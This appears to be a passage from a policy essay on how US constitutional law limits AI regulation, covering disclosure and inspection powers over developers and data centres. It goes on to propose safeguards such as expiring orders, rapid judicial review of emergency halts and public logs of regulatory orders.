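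The First Amendment protects companies more strongly when a law requires them to report opinions rather than facts. Courts usually allow rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A duty to report the number of chips in a training run should therefore be fairly safe from challenge, but a developer would have a stronger objection to a law that made it publish its views on which risks were acceptable.

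The Fourth Amendment also gives businesses some protection from searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. A neutral plan for choosing which workplaces to inspect could justify the warrant, even without evidence of a violation. An AI regulator could likewise select data centres at random from a register.

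Inspectors can enter businesses in a few closely regulated industries, including gun dealing and mining, without a warrant if the law limits when, where and what they may search. Data centres probably don't qualify. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to hotels. It struck down a rule that made hotel owners show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners who refused could be arrested before they had a chance to ask a neutral official to review the demand. A cloud company's customer list is a similar record, so a law requiring companies to hand it over should allow the same review.

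Customers have less protection than the company. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), people generally have no constitutional right to stop a bank from giving their records to the government, and courts would probably treat cloud billing records similarly. The Supreme Court made an exception for long-term phone location records in 2018. It would probably give more protection to a customer's stored code and messages than to the number of chips on its bill.

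A company can't withhold its records by claiming the right against self-incrimination, which belongs to individuals. Its trade secrets have some protection, because under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep confidential. This is another reason to decide, before developers submit a safety report, which parts of it will become public.

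### Safeguards to write into the law

Constitutional limits leave plenty of room for misuse, so a law that creates these powers should add limits of its own. The most useful may be limits on what information officials can collect and how they can use it. A regulator needs to know the size of a training run, its location, the security around it and the results of safety tests, but it rarely needs customers' messages. The law could also forbid other departments from using developers' reports to the regulator in contract disputes. Without that rule, the Pentagon could use a developer's honest account of its model's faults against the developer in their next negotiation.

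Judicial review of an emergency halt has to be quick enough to matter. A judge could examine the order within, say, three days, in private if the evidence is secret, while the halt stays in force. The court would also need a clear standard. When Anthropic asked the appeals court in April to suspend the second designation during the case, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in military purchasing during a war, and sided with the government. Courts will usually do the same if the legal test is only whether national security is at stake. If the law instead required the government to show evidence of a specific danger, and the court to examine whether similar models pose it too, a judge would have factual claims to check.

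If an order has an expiry date, officials must justify it again to extend it. The FRONTIER Act would require a new finding to renew a 90-day halt, but the Commerce Department's power to restore its restrictions on Anthropic has no publicly reported end date. Reporting duties should also expire, perhaps after five years, so that the legislature has to decide whether the reports have been useful enough to keep requiring them.

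To help outsiders notice favouritism, a regulator could publish a list of its orders after a delay, with the developer, the type of danger, how long each order lasted and whether a court overturned it. Even a few cases would be informative. If five developers were equally likely to receive each order, there would be only a 4% chance that three orders all went to the same one. The developers are not equally risky, so such a pattern wouldn't prove bias, but it would justify asking for an explanation. The list should also include requests like the one to OpenAI, or officials could avoid scrutiny by asking instead of ordering.

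Legislative approval of new thresholds is hard to arrange in the United States. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. Congress can reject an agency's rule with a resolution of both chambers, but the president can veto the resolution. A better design would let the regulator change a compute threshold immediately, with the change lapsing after a year unless Congress passed it into law. The regulator could then keep up with frontier training compute, which has recently been quadrupling each year, without gaining a permanent power to decide whom the law covers.

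Most of these safeguards protect companies from the government. The public also needs protection from a government that restricts everyone's AI except its own. The dispute with the Pentagon began over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a licensing system that exempted military models would leave those uses unexamined. The law could require the same safety tests for models that the government trains or buys, with security-cleared inspectors who report to the legislature instead of the department using the models.
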